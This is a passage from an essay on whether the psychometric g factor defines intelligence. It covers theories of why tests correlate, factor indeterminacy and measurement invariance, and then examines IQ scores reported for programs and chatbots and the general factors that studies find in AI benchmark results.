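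In Thomson's model the elements add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway think executive and specific processes cannot make up for each other in this way, because a person must succeed at both to solve a problem. In a simplified version, the chances of success multiply. Suppose someone can meet the executive demands of a verbal problem 95 percent of the time. If their chance of handling the words rises from 60 to 90 percent, their chance of a correct answer rises from 57 to about 86 percent. For someone who can meet the executive demands only half the time, the same verbal improvement raises the chance of a correct answer from 30 to 45 percent.

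The executive processes act as a bottleneck. When they are weak, a person's special strengths have less effect on the scores, so the theory predicts that tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability. The one-factor model has the same loadings at every level of ability, so it predicts no such difference. According to van der Maas and colleagues, researchers have often reported stronger correlations in low-scoring groups but have not replicated them consistently. The theory also explains why fluid reasoning is so close to *g*, since reasoning problems rely heavily on executive processes.

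Kovacs and Conway argue that there are several executive processes and that no single one is responsible for all the correlations. This is their reply to the objection that executive processes are just *g* under a more modern name. They see *g* as a summary of the scores, not a cause of them.

The theories differ most clearly in what should happen when somebody's abilities change.

| | Why tests correlate | Effect of a lasting improvement in one component |
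|---|---|---|
| Single cause | All of them depend on *g* | If *g* improves, every score rises in proportion to its loading. If a specific ability improves, only its own test is affected |
| Sampling | They use some of the same elements | Only the tests that use the improved element are affected |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another to grow | The improved ability gains most, and the others gain a little |
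| Process overlap | Many tests need the same executive processes | The effect on a test depends on how well the person meets its other demands |

In the mutualism simulation, adding one unit to the resources for a single ability eventually raises that ability by 1.14 units and each of the others by 0.19. A short course of practice would be a poor test of this, because it might raise an ability temporarily without changing the resources that limit it.

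### When a change of tests changes the variable

The effect of replacing one test with another depends on whether *g* causes the scores or summarizes them. In a reflective model, *g* causes the scores, so the tests are interchangeable signs of it, and a better selection measures the same thing more precisely. In a formative model, the psychologist constructs *g* from the scores, so different tests produce a different variable.

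Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, argue that *g* must be formative if mutualism or sampling is correct. They compare *g* to an index of share prices, which does not cause economic growth, and to general health. They think searching for a gene or brain area for *g* would be as fruitless as searching for a gene for health or the part of the body where health is located. Components such as working memory may well depend on identifiable processes in the brain even if *g* does not.

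On this view, no set of tests is uniquely correct. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom would choose the tests that best predict success at school or work, or add tests of abilities that society has come to value, such as computational thinking. They say the score might even include how many books someone owns, if mutual influence extends to people's surroundings. Intelligence as an index is whatever the tests measure, so Boring's definition becomes literally true. But they doubt that "measurement" is still the right word, since there is no separate quantity to measure.

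Somebody has to decide what goes into an index, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use *g* in place of a definition. But the practical consequences may be small. In Thomson's model, two large batteries that sample the same pool will rank people almost identically, even though neither measures a common cause. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept that indices made from different tests may correlate highly. The choice of tests will matter more when somebody wants to include a new kind of ability or test a population in which the abilities correlate differently.

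### Where to put the axes

Factor analysis has other limits that do not depend on mutualism or sampling. If the tests involve more than one independent ability, many sets of factors can describe the same correlations. Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist who studies the genetics of behaviour, gives an example in Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition* (2007). Suppose that people have two unrelated abilities, *h* and *i*, and that every test requires some of each. All the tests will correlate positively even though there is no general ability.

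The table adds numbers to his example. The last two columns describe the same tests using an equal blend of *h* and *i*, which one might call *g*, and the contrast between *h* and *i*.

| | Loading on *h* | Loading on *i* | Loading on the blend | Loading on the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Test B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| Test C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

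The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For A and B, the first description gives 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the second gives 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The other correlations match too, so no further data on these correlations could show which description is right.

Thurstone preferred axes on which each test loads highly on as few factors as possible, so his analyses emphasised separate abilities. Spearman's followers preferred to extract the largest common dimension first. Turkheimer compares that dimension to the Greenwich meridian, which is useful for navigation but is not a physical feature of the Earth. He does not object to using *g* for broad predictions, such as of job performance, but he does object to expecting a matching structure in the brain or the genes.

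The general factor is slightly less arbitrary than the comparison with the Greenwich meridian implies. A conference chose Greenwich and could have chosen Paris, whereas the correlations themselves determine which dimension is largest, and different test batteries mostly yield the same one. It does not follow that a single ability produced the correlations.

Thurstone's separate abilities also turned out to correlate, so a defender of *g* can extract a general factor from those correlations. In a note to *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi points out that this general factor might not be an ability. Verbal, spatial and problem-solving skills could be located in different parts of the brain, and training one might do nothing for the others. They would still correlate if good nutrition and schooling improved all of them. The single cause behind the scores would then be the quality of a child's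 upbringing. A defender of *g* therefore needs to show that the common cause is an ability.

### Factor scores are not fully determined

Even if the one-factor model is exactly right, so that there is no choice of axes, the tests do not determine how much *g* each person has. Shalizi explains why with an argument he traces to E. B. Wilson in 1928. If repeated testing removed all chance error, ten tests would still give only ten equations for each person, with eleven unknowns (*g* and the ten specific abilities). A high scorer might have a high *g*, or a moderate *g* and strong specific abilities.

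The size of the problem depends on ρ, the correlation between *g* and its best estimate from the tests. Let *u* be that estimate, rescaled to have a variance of 1. Then

g = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) v

where *v* is the part of *g* that the tests cannot reach. Since *v* is uncorrelated with every test, one can reverse its sign and obtain another variable:

g′ = ρu − √(1 − ρ²) v

This version has the same variance as *g* and the same correlation with each test, so it fits the data equally well. Its correlation with *g* is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1, the lowest that two equally valid versions can have.

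| Number of tests, each with a loading of 0.7 | Correlation of *g* with its best estimate (ρ) | Lowest correlation between two valid versions of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

With four tests, two sets of scores that fit the model perfectly could correlate at only 0.59, even though the estimate looks very good at 0.89. This is the worst case, and most pairs would correlate more strongly.

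Shalizi concludes that *g* cannot provide an operational definition of intelligence. He is right about the *g* of Spearman's model, because no procedure recovers it exactly from the scores. A psychologist can calculate a weighted sum of scores exactly, but this sum is an index, with the drawbacks that van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom describe. Shalizi adds that sums from different batteries would agree only "by sheer luck". That is much too pessimistic, because sums from broad batteries agree closely.

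Realists can answer that adding tests reduces the uncertainty. For 42 tests with loadings of 0.6, roughly the size of the Minnesota collection, the lowest possible correlation is 0.92. This is a good answer to the worry about scores if the extra tests share only *g*. It does not show that *g* is a single cause, because adding tests also gives a better estimate of the sum of Thomson's elements.

### Evidence from outside the tests

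In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Dalliard complains that Shalizi leaves out the best evidence for *g*. Realists do have evidence besides the correlations between tests, but much of it would be equally likely if *g* had many causes.

A sum of many abilities can predict examination results or job performance as well as a single ability can, and critics of *g* have willingly used *g* for that purpose. One of them, Godfrey Thomson, wrote at the end of the 1930s, "Surely the real defence of g is simply that it has proved useful" (quoted in Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008, *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike*). He had extensive experience with testing. About 500,000 children a year took the English examination for secondary school at the age of eleven, and he or his staff were involved in testing 160,000 of them.

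Heritability, the share of the differences within a group that genetic differences account for, does not settle the matter either. Van der Maas and colleagues cite twin studies that put it between 0.5 and 0.8 for mental tests, IQ and *g*, while Shalizi prefers an estimate of 0.34 for IQ. But any sum of heritable parts is heritable, even a meaningless one such as Shalizi's example of a person's height plus the level of fat in their blood.

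Jensen found that, in several sets of data, the tests with higher loadings on *g* were also more heritable. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by assuming that the genetic influences on different resources correlate slightly, and they admit that correlated resources undermine the idea behind their model. The pattern therefore favours some common genetic influence, though other researchers have criticised Jensen's method.

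The effects of particular genes would be a better test. A genetic variant that acts through *g* should affect every test in proportion to that test's *g* loading, whereas one that acts on a single ability should affect that ability most, even if mutualism spreads some of the benefit to others. Sarraf and colleagues reported stronger direct genetic effects on knowledge tests, which would fit the second pattern, but they called the signal weak.

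Studies of the brain have a similar limitation. Tredoux gives the correlation between brain size and intelligence as about 0.4 in adults. A larger brain might provide more of Thomson's elements or more resources for several abilities, so the correlation is consistent with all the theories. To support a single cause, a brain measure would have to account for the correlations between tests. Two tests that each have a loading of 0.7 on *g* correlate at 0.49. If the brain measure were *g*, that correlation would disappear among people with the same score on the measure. If the measure correlated at only 0.4 with *g*, and with the tests only through *g*, the correlation would fall only to about 0.45. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote in 2006 that there was no generally accepted candidate for the single cause, including speed, working memory and brain size.

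Testing the same children repeatedly could better distinguish the theories. If vocabulary helps reasoning develop, then of two eight-year-olds who reason equally well, the one with the larger vocabulary should improve more in reasoning over the next two years. If the extra vocabulary is only a specific ability, it should make no difference. Researchers would have to account carefully for measurement error, because a larger vocabulary might also mean that the first reasoning test underestimated that child's reasoning. Even clear evidence for mutualism would not rule out a common cause, because children's resources might be correlated from the start while their abilities also help one another grow.

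## Why a factor found among people does not place a machine on the same scale

Even if studies of children showed *g* to be a single cause of people's test scores, that would establish only the third premise. The fourth makes *g* the meaning of "intelligence" for any agent, including a machine. Everything psychologists know about *g* comes from comparing people with one another. A factor found this way describes how the members of a group differ. It leaves out whatever they all share, and it may not apply to something outside the group.

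### Differences between people and processes within a person

In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, which concerns variables that researchers infer from scores because they cannot observe them directly, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) examined the claim that Einstein could not have produced E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. They imagined him taking an IQ test and reaching the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, remembers Fibonacci and writes down 13. This account mentions perception, memory and insight, but none of its steps involves general intelligence. General intelligence enters the explanation only when somebody asks why Einstein scored higher than another person.

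Borsboom and colleagues think that someone who says Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent is really comparing him with less intelligent people. Height is different, because Einstein could put on platform shoes and reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Nobody has shown that changing one person's intelligence would have the same effects as replacing that person with somebody else.

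Suppose that people with John's standing on *g* have a 70 percent chance of getting an item right. This could mean that John himself would succeed seven times in ten, or that 70 percent of the people at his level would always succeed and the other 30 percent would always fail. A single testing session cannot distinguish these possibilities. Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person's scores varied over time in their own way, with one factor for some people and two or more for others. When the researchers compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted very well. So a single factor in a group does not imply that a single process is at work in each member.

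This distinction mattered in a dispute about evolution. Kanazawa (2004), in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, proposed that *g* evolved to deal with problems that were new to our ancestors, such as a fire spreading from a tree struck by lightning. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, replied that such an ability, if humans have one, would not be *g*. Every normal person has a heart, but a person has only a position on *g*. Borsboom and Dolan quote Jensen, who wrote that psychologists could in theory study intelligence in one person but could never have discovered *g* that way.

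Kanazawa answered that people also differ in traits that all humans share. All humans walk on two legs, for example, yet some run faster than others. *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* rejects the inference that *g* therefore measures a universal ability. Kanazawa's own example shows why the inference is risky, since a horse runs faster than any human but does not walk on two legs. Similarly, a machine could get high scores on tests that rank people without having the abilities that people use to take them.

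Not everyone accepts such a sharp separation. *General Intelligence and Evolutionary Adaptation* (2017) describes the relationship between *g* and general intelligence as controversial, since realists think the abilities associated with *g* correspond to physical functions of the brain. Weinberger objected to the 2003 article that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individual people. Borsboom (2015) acknowledged in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this objection reveals the strong assumptions behind such models. The objection is a good one, because it is hard to see how *g* could cause a difference between two people's scores without affecting either person. But even if *g* is a property of human brains that raises or lowers all of a person's scores, a machine may not have that property.

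Test makers also remove items that everyone passes, as Terman did with items that were too easy, because such items do not help to rank people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, point out that ordinary IQ tests therefore miss important elements of intelligence that almost all humans share. Some of these appear only in tests for young children, animals or people with intellectual disabilities. A tester can assume that an adult knows a cup still exists when it is behind a box, but not that an unfamiliar machine does.

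The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has complained that writers on AI confuse two senses of "intelligence". Psychologists use the word for both the cognitive abilities that humans share and the differences in ability that IQ tests measure. He thinks people mix these up when they imagine a superintelligence as somebody with an IQ of 900.

### A thousand identical polymaths

Generality, the range of tasks one agent can do, is different from *g*. If a thousand identical polymaths each scored 95 out of 100 on ten tests, from algebra to poetry, there would be no correlations to calculate because their scores wouldn't differ. If luck moved each score up or down by a couple of points, the correlations would be about zero. A psychologist would find no general factor in either case, although everyone in the group did very well on all ten tests.

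Suppose a thousand people are bad at all ten tests and average 10 points on each. Some understand the instructions a little better than others, which shifts all of a person's scores together, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Luck shifts each score separately, with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between any two tests is then 4² / (4² + 2²), or 0.80. The general factor accounts for 80 percent of the variance, far more than in any ordinary human battery, even though the group can hardly do any of the tasks.

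The table adds a group of specialists, equally divided among the ten subjects, and a group that combines the polymaths with the weak performers.

| Group | Scores out of 100 | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Identical polymaths | About 95 on every test | 0 |
| Weak performers | About 10 on every test | 0.80 |
| Specialists | About 95 on one test and 10 on the other nine | −0.11 |
| Polymaths and weak performers together | About 95 on every test or about 10 on every test | Above 0.99 |

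Neither the polymaths nor the specialists produce a general factor when analysed separately, although they are at opposite extremes of generality. The combined group produces an almost perfect factor, but it mostly reflects which group each person came from. Researchers who analysed people and machines together could get a similar result and mistake it for a common scale of intelligence.

A psychologist could find out how general a polymath's abilities are by testing that person alone, but finding *g* requires comparing many people. Unfortunately, both are called "general". Some researchers have proposed formal measures of generality.

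The realist can reasonably reply that, if the polymaths are human, they would all score high on a factor found among ordinary people, and that the factor disappears within their own group only because they all have the same amount of *g*. A thermometer still works in a room where the temperature is the same everywhere. But this reply uses a scale from one group to measure another, so the tests have to work the same way in both.

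In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) discuss whether *g* could help people build a machine with human-level general ability. Many such projects copy features of the brain, so their designers might hope to copy whatever makes human intelligence general. Serpico and Frixione warn them against relying on *g* because psychometric *g* is a property of a population, not a mechanism that an engineer could reproduce, and the evidence for a corresponding mechanism in the brain is weak.

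They also doubt that building a general-purpose mechanism into a machine is the right strategy. This doesn't follow so easily, because even if human intelligence comes from many separate processes, a machine might achieve the same range of abilities in another way. Large language models are at least a partial counterexample, since a single network can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

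### When a test works the same way in two groups

Psychologists call the condition for using one scale in two groups measurement invariance. To check it, they write a person's score on a test as

x = τ + λη + e

This is the one-factor model with η in place of *g* and one new term, the intercept τ, which is the expected score of a person whose η is 0. The scores are now in their original units, so the loading, λ, is the number of points by which the expected score rises when η rises by one, rather than a correlation.

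A person with standing η on the factor has an expected score of τ + λη, where τ is the intercept and λ is the loading. Expected scores are the same in both groups at every level of η only if the groups have the same τ and λ. If the intercepts differ, the test favours one group even when its members are no better on the factor. If the loadings differ, one group's scores rise more steeply with the factor, so the advantage changes with ability.

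Suppose that the expected score on an arithmetic test taken without a calculator is 50 + 10η, where η is a person's general ability, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a calculator, the expected score is 95 + η, because nearly everybody gets nearly everything right. An average person with a calculator will score about 95. A tester who doesn't know about the calculator will use the norms for people without one and estimate η as (95 − 50) / 10, or 4.5, which corresponds to an IQ of about 168. The tester's calculation is correct, but the score is no longer good evidence of the person's general ability.

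Invariance also has a consequence that researchers can test. If two groups differ only in their average standing on the factor, the difference between them on each test must be proportional to that test's loading. For example, a group that is half a standard deviation higher on the factor should score 0.40 standard deviations higher on a test with a standardised loading of 0.8, and 0.30 higher on a test with a loading of 0.6. If it scores much higher on one test and the same on the other, the groups differ in something besides the factor.

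Even two generations of the same population can fail this check. The Flynn effect, the long rise in test performance, has historically been strongest in fluid reasoning. Suppose that a later generation is 0.1 standard deviations better at vocabulary, which has a *g* loading of 0.8, and 0.9 better at visual puzzles, which have a loading of 0.7. The vocabulary gain implies that *g* rose by 0.1 / 0.8 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points, while the puzzle gain implies a rise of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 19 points. An increase in *g* alone could not produce both results.

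Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, checked five intelligence tests for invariance between generations and concluded that it did not hold because some subtests were biased. Two people from different generations could have the same standing on the factors but different expected scores on those subtests. The rise in scores between generations therefore cannot be only a rise in the factors that the tests measure.

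Flynn saw little wrong with *g* as a description of differences between individuals, but he did not think it suited changes over a lifetime or between generations. Turkheimer, who quotes him in the Cato Unbound essay, thought this conceded far too much and objected to *g* even for individual differences. Even if Flynn is right about individuals, *g* may not apply to machines. People born a few decades apart have the same kind of brain and mostly speak the same language, yet the tests do not work quite the same way for both generations. A computer program has a completely different structure and history, so researchers have much less reason to assume invariance. They also cannot estimate the loadings for machines by testing only one.

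### One machine with several IQs

Imagine a machine that takes five tests with human norms. Its scores, in standard deviations above or below the human average, are as follows:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | +3 |
| Arithmetic | +3 |
| Digit span (repeating a list of digits) | +4 |
| Physical assembly | −2 |
| Novel visual puzzles | −1 |

The machine is invented and does not represent any current model. It averages 3.3 standard deviations above the human mean on the first three tests and 1.5 below it on the last two.

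An IQ score would make the contrast greater. Few people are exceptional on several tests at once, so the average of several scores varies less between people than a single score does, and the publisher's norms allow for this. If the tests all have a loading of 0.6, they correlate at 0.36, and the average of three tests has a standard deviation of 0.76. The machine's average of 3.3 is therefore 4.4 standard deviations above the mean for such averages.

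| Tests in the battery | Machine's average | IQ on human norms |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, arithmetic and digit span | +3.3 | 166 |
| All five | +1.4 | 130 |
| Vocabulary, physical assembly and visual puzzles | 0 | 100 |
| Physical assembly and visual puzzles | −1.5 | 73 |

The same machine ranks as more intelligent than almost everyone, exactly average, or in the bottom 4 percent, depending on which tests the examiner uses. All three results are calculated correctly. Using all five tests does not solve the problem, because adding two more tests of movement or two more of memory could change the result again.

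A human profile this uneven would be extraordinarily rare. The machine's averages on the two sets of tests differ by 4.8, which is more than six times the standard deviation of that gap among people under the one-factor model (0.73). Under that model, 95 percent of people have a gap of less than about 1.4 in either direction. Even if the tests in each set also had loadings of 0.4 on a group factor of their own, only about one person in 160 million would have a gap as large as the machine's in the same direction.

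That figure should not be taken literally, since no model is reliable so far from the average. A brain injury or a disability that affects movement can also produce a very uneven profile. But the figure does show why the choice of tests matters less for most people. Someone who does well on a few varied tests will probably do fairly well on others, so an examiner can leave some out. The machine's good vocabulary scores don't guarantee that it can put together a jigsaw.

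### Programs and chatbots that took IQ tests

Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) describes a simple program that did well on IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of Perl code and began as a third-year student's part-time project. The program identified the type of question by looking for set phrases, such as "What is the next number in the sequence". For a number series, it tried standard patterns such as adding or multiplying by the same amount. For word puzzles, it searched a list of about 25,000 words. If asked for two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", for instance, it could try every ending until it found "de".

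Sanghi and Dowe gave a computer program twelve IQ tests, and its average score was 96. On eight tests by Hans Eysenck it scored between 95 and 112.5, close to an average person, but it scored only 59 and 60 on two others. These differences are far too large for a typical person, whose scores on two good tests differ by more than 10 points only about one time in seven. Some of the twelve came from websites and may not have been good tests, but the differences also fit the tests' content. The program did well on tests that emphasised calculation and logical patterns, and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

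The researchers rewrote most of the questions in a form the program could read, and when it could not handle a question, they gave it the average mark for guessing. Despite this help, the result is a strong counterexample to the idea that an IQ near 100 always means the same thing. A person with that score can hold a conversation and find the way home, while this program could not recognise a slightly reworded question.

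In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to submit their programs to a specially designed battery of intelligence tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that examiners could easily make a battery that the Perl program would fail. But the examiners would have to keep changing it as programs improved, and selecting items because machines fail them helps tell machines from people without measuring intelligence.

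Spearman's indifference of the indicator does not carry over to machines. His principle applies to tests whose loadings are known, and working out a loading requires a population. There is no obvious population of machines, since programmers can create whatever they like, including a program that fails easy items and passes hard ones. Human loadings are a poor substitute because they do not reliably predict which tasks programs can do. Plain arithmetic has a low loading and is easy for programs, but the Perl program also did well on number series, which have high loadings. Many programs of the time could not read distorted letters, which people do almost without thinking.

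Chatbots score much higher than the Perl program. The website TrackingAI regularly gives them a public test from Mensa Norway and another test that it keeps offline, so that models are less likely to have seen the questions during training. According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), the public test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, the testers may repeat the question up to ten times. The results below come from news reports about the website.

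| Model | Test | Reported IQ |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | Public | 136 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Unpublished | 116 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (spring 2026) | Public, in pictures | 145 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (spring 2026) | Public, in words | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (spring 2026) | Public, in words | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (spring 2026) | Public, in pictures | Below 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Unpublished | 136 |

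CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports scores for o3 on two tests that are 20 points apart. The most obvious explanation is that the public puzzles, or discussions of them, were in the model's training data. That would be a clear failure of invariance, because someone who has memorised the answers will score high regardless of how well they reason. But one test might also be harder for machines than the other, and a single comparison is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

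Memorisation cannot explain a higher score on the unpublished test than on the public one. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 Pro an IQ of 130 on the unpublished test and 73 on the public one. It also gives 73 to the text version of GPT-5.4 Pro, so one of these figures could be a mistake. Reported records are also inconsistent. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* credits GPT-5.2 Pro with 147 on the public test, but Mreža later described 145 as this year's best result.

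The contrast between pictures and words is more informative, because the puzzles are meant to be the same. GPT-5.4 Pro did 72 points better with pictures, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 did at least 30 points better with words. A description can make a puzzle easier by pointing out which features matter. Sanghi and Dowe had already worried that a person who translated a picture into symbols for their program would do too much of the work. A picture also tests a model's vision as well as its reasoning. Whatever the cause, the surface form of the questions made a large difference to the scores, which the indifference of the indicator rules out for tests with equal loadings.

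By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had become the first model to score above 130 on the unpublished test, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Its Sol and Terra versions both scored 136, and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. A person with an IQ of 136 scores higher than about 99 percent of the norm group, and it is reasonable to say that the model solved these puzzles as well as such a person. But the puzzles are all of one kind. Raven's matrices, a similar test, had a loading of only 0.67 even among people in the Minnesota data, and nobody has shown that the same loading applies to chatbots.

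### Could indifference be the mark of a general machine?

A defender of *g* can accept all these examples and still argue that a truly general machine would do about as well on one varied battery of tests as on another, just as people do. On this view, the Perl program's scores depended on the choice of tests because the program was narrow, and the chatbots' scores depended on whether they received pictures or words because their abilities were still uneven. Similar scores across batteries would then be evidence that a machine had general intelligence, and their absence would be a fault in the machine rather than in the scale.

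The indifference of the indicator may come to describe machines better as they improve, if large gaps between picture and word scores were common in the spring and had disappeared from the best models by July. ETtoday provides some support, reporting that the versions of GPT-5.6 that work from pictures scored 136, the same as the others. But this is only one kind of puzzle, and the reports leave out how much a model's score varies when it retakes the test.

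Better evidence would come from many different tests, chosen by people who did not know the machine's strengths and could not change the selection afterwards. At least some of the tests should be new, so that neither the machine nor its developers could prepare for them. The testers could then compare the machine's profile of scores with people's profiles. In the earlier example, 95 percent of people had a gap of less than 1.4 between two sets of tests. If the machine's gaps stayed within such limits for most ways of dividing the tests, its abilities would be about as even as a typical person's, and the choice of tests would matter no more for the machine than for people.

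Testers would also want the machine to do worse on items that people find harder, and to give the same answer when the names or format in a question change. The tests should be hard enough that the machine gets some items wrong. If it gets everything right on every test, its profile looks even, but harder tests might reveal large differences between its scores.

A successful result would be evidence of generality, but not of *g*. The testers would be comparing one machine's abilities with one another, which doesn't require calculating any correlations across machines. The polymaths would pass the same examination even though their scores contain no general factor.

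An even profile is also an odd requirement. People can usually repeat about seven digits, so a score four standard deviations above average means repeating perhaps a dozen. Any computer can store millions. A machine that was otherwise like a typical person would have a very uneven profile because of its memory. Its designers could make the profile more even by making its memory worse, but that would hardly make the machine more intelligent.

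The defender could avoid this by requiring a minimum instead of an even profile. A machine would count as generally intelligent if it reached, say, the human average on every mental test, and an enormous digit span would not count against it. This is a sensible standard, but it makes the list of tests more important, since a single failure would disqualify the machine. Somebody would have to decide whether a chatbot without hands must take a jigsaw test. Jensen's definition might excuse it because the task depends on the muscles, although Wechsler's intelligence scale includes one. The correlations among people's scores cannot settle whether the test should count for a machine.

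Machines could still have a general factor of their own. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo left this possibility open in 2012, objecting only to applying human factor loadings to machines. To find such a factor, researchers need scores from a large and varied set of machines, which they have since obtained by comparing AI models on many benchmarks.

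## General factors in the benchmark scores of AI models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school mathematics problems or programming exercises, used to score AI models. To look for a general factor, a researcher makes the same kind of table that Spearman made for his schoolboys, with models in place of boys and benchmarks in place of school subjects, and then does the same calculation as for people.

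AI models are a much stranger population than the people who take intelligence tests. Developers build new models to beat older ones, often by modifying an existing model, and they choose which scores to publish. They also stop reporting old benchmarks when harder ones appear. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, and 58 percent of the possible scores were missing.

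The number of benchmarks affects the result too. If *K* benchmarks all correlate at *r* with one another, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 percent of the variance in scores with five benchmarks and 51 percent with forty. A high percentage from a few benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than the same percentage from many.

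### From *g* to "artificial general ability"

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. A single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variance in their scores on 22 tests. A single factor also accounted for 85 percent of the variance among 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language tests. Ilić reported finding *g* in language models and urged developers to treat improvements in *g* as their main measure of progress.

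Ilić also compared the general factors of different test batteries, as psychologists had done with people. He drew 20 tests at random from a pool of 60, split them into two batteries of ten, and correlated the two general factors. Over 100 repetitions, the correlation averaged 0.99, as high as in the Minnesota study. But the Minnesota batteries came from different psychologists, while Ilić drew all of his from one pool, in which 57 of the 60 tests were subjects from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU. Random splitting makes tests correlate about as strongly across the batteries as within them. The tests he analysed correlated at 0.84 on average, and at that level the earlier formula gives a correlation of 0.98 between two batteries of ten. The agreement is therefore evidence of little more than high correlations between scores on different parts of the exam.

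Many models on the leaderboard are also slightly altered versions of the same few originals. Ilić and Gignac (2024) dealt with this problem in the version they published in the journal *Intelligence*. They started with 3,862 models and, in their strictest sample, kept the 591 that they considered distinct enough. On 12 tests, the general factor now accounted for 66 percent of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the study, gives the average loading as 0.81. There was also a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

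The published version was also more cautious about the name. Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" (AGA) rather than artificial general intelligence, partly because their battery had no spatial tests. It also had no tests of short-term memory or processing speed, and they thought its tests of fluid reasoning were at best acceptable. They asked whether the factor might represent achievement rather than intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier in 2024 that a test of intelligence must be new to the test taker, and that language models, given how developers train them, may show more evidence of achievement or expertise than of intelligence. Krakauer expands AGA as "artificial general achievement".

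The correlations could not show whether the general factor should be called "intelligence" or "achievement". Suppose that every model has memorised some of the answers, and that a weaker model knows 40 percent of them on every benchmark while a better one knows 80 percent. The benchmarks will correlate perfectly and yield a perfect general factor. Models that worked out the same proportions of the answers by reasoning would produce identical scores. To choose between the two names, Ilić and Gignac needed a definition of intelligence that specifies whether novelty matters, and information about what the models had seen in training. They also mention researchers who require self-awareness or the capacity for self-improvement, which none of the 12 tests assessed. Someone who holds that stricter definition can accept all the article's results without calling the factor intelligence.

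### One factor or several

Other studies have found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, in what they believed was the first analysis of this kind. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance, and they interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three-factor model fitted rather poorly, as they expected with so few language models, but a second statistical method also gave three factors.

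These results can support either three separate factors or a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, because the three factors correlated with one another, as Thurstone's separate abilities did. Comprehension correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated 0.22. In a one-factor model, the loading of comprehension would be √(0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22), or almost exactly 1. This doesn't establish that comprehension is the general factor, because with 29 models the 0.22 could easily have been zero or 0.5.

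*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. All ten loadings were above 0.76. The researchers treated this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a limitation of current benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. They used this limitation to argue for their own benchmark of more basic cognitive tasks, whereas Ilić had taken a similar pattern as a reason to run fewer tests.

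Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, analysed scores on recent benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

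| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance together |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | One factor, 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66%, and one narrower factor |
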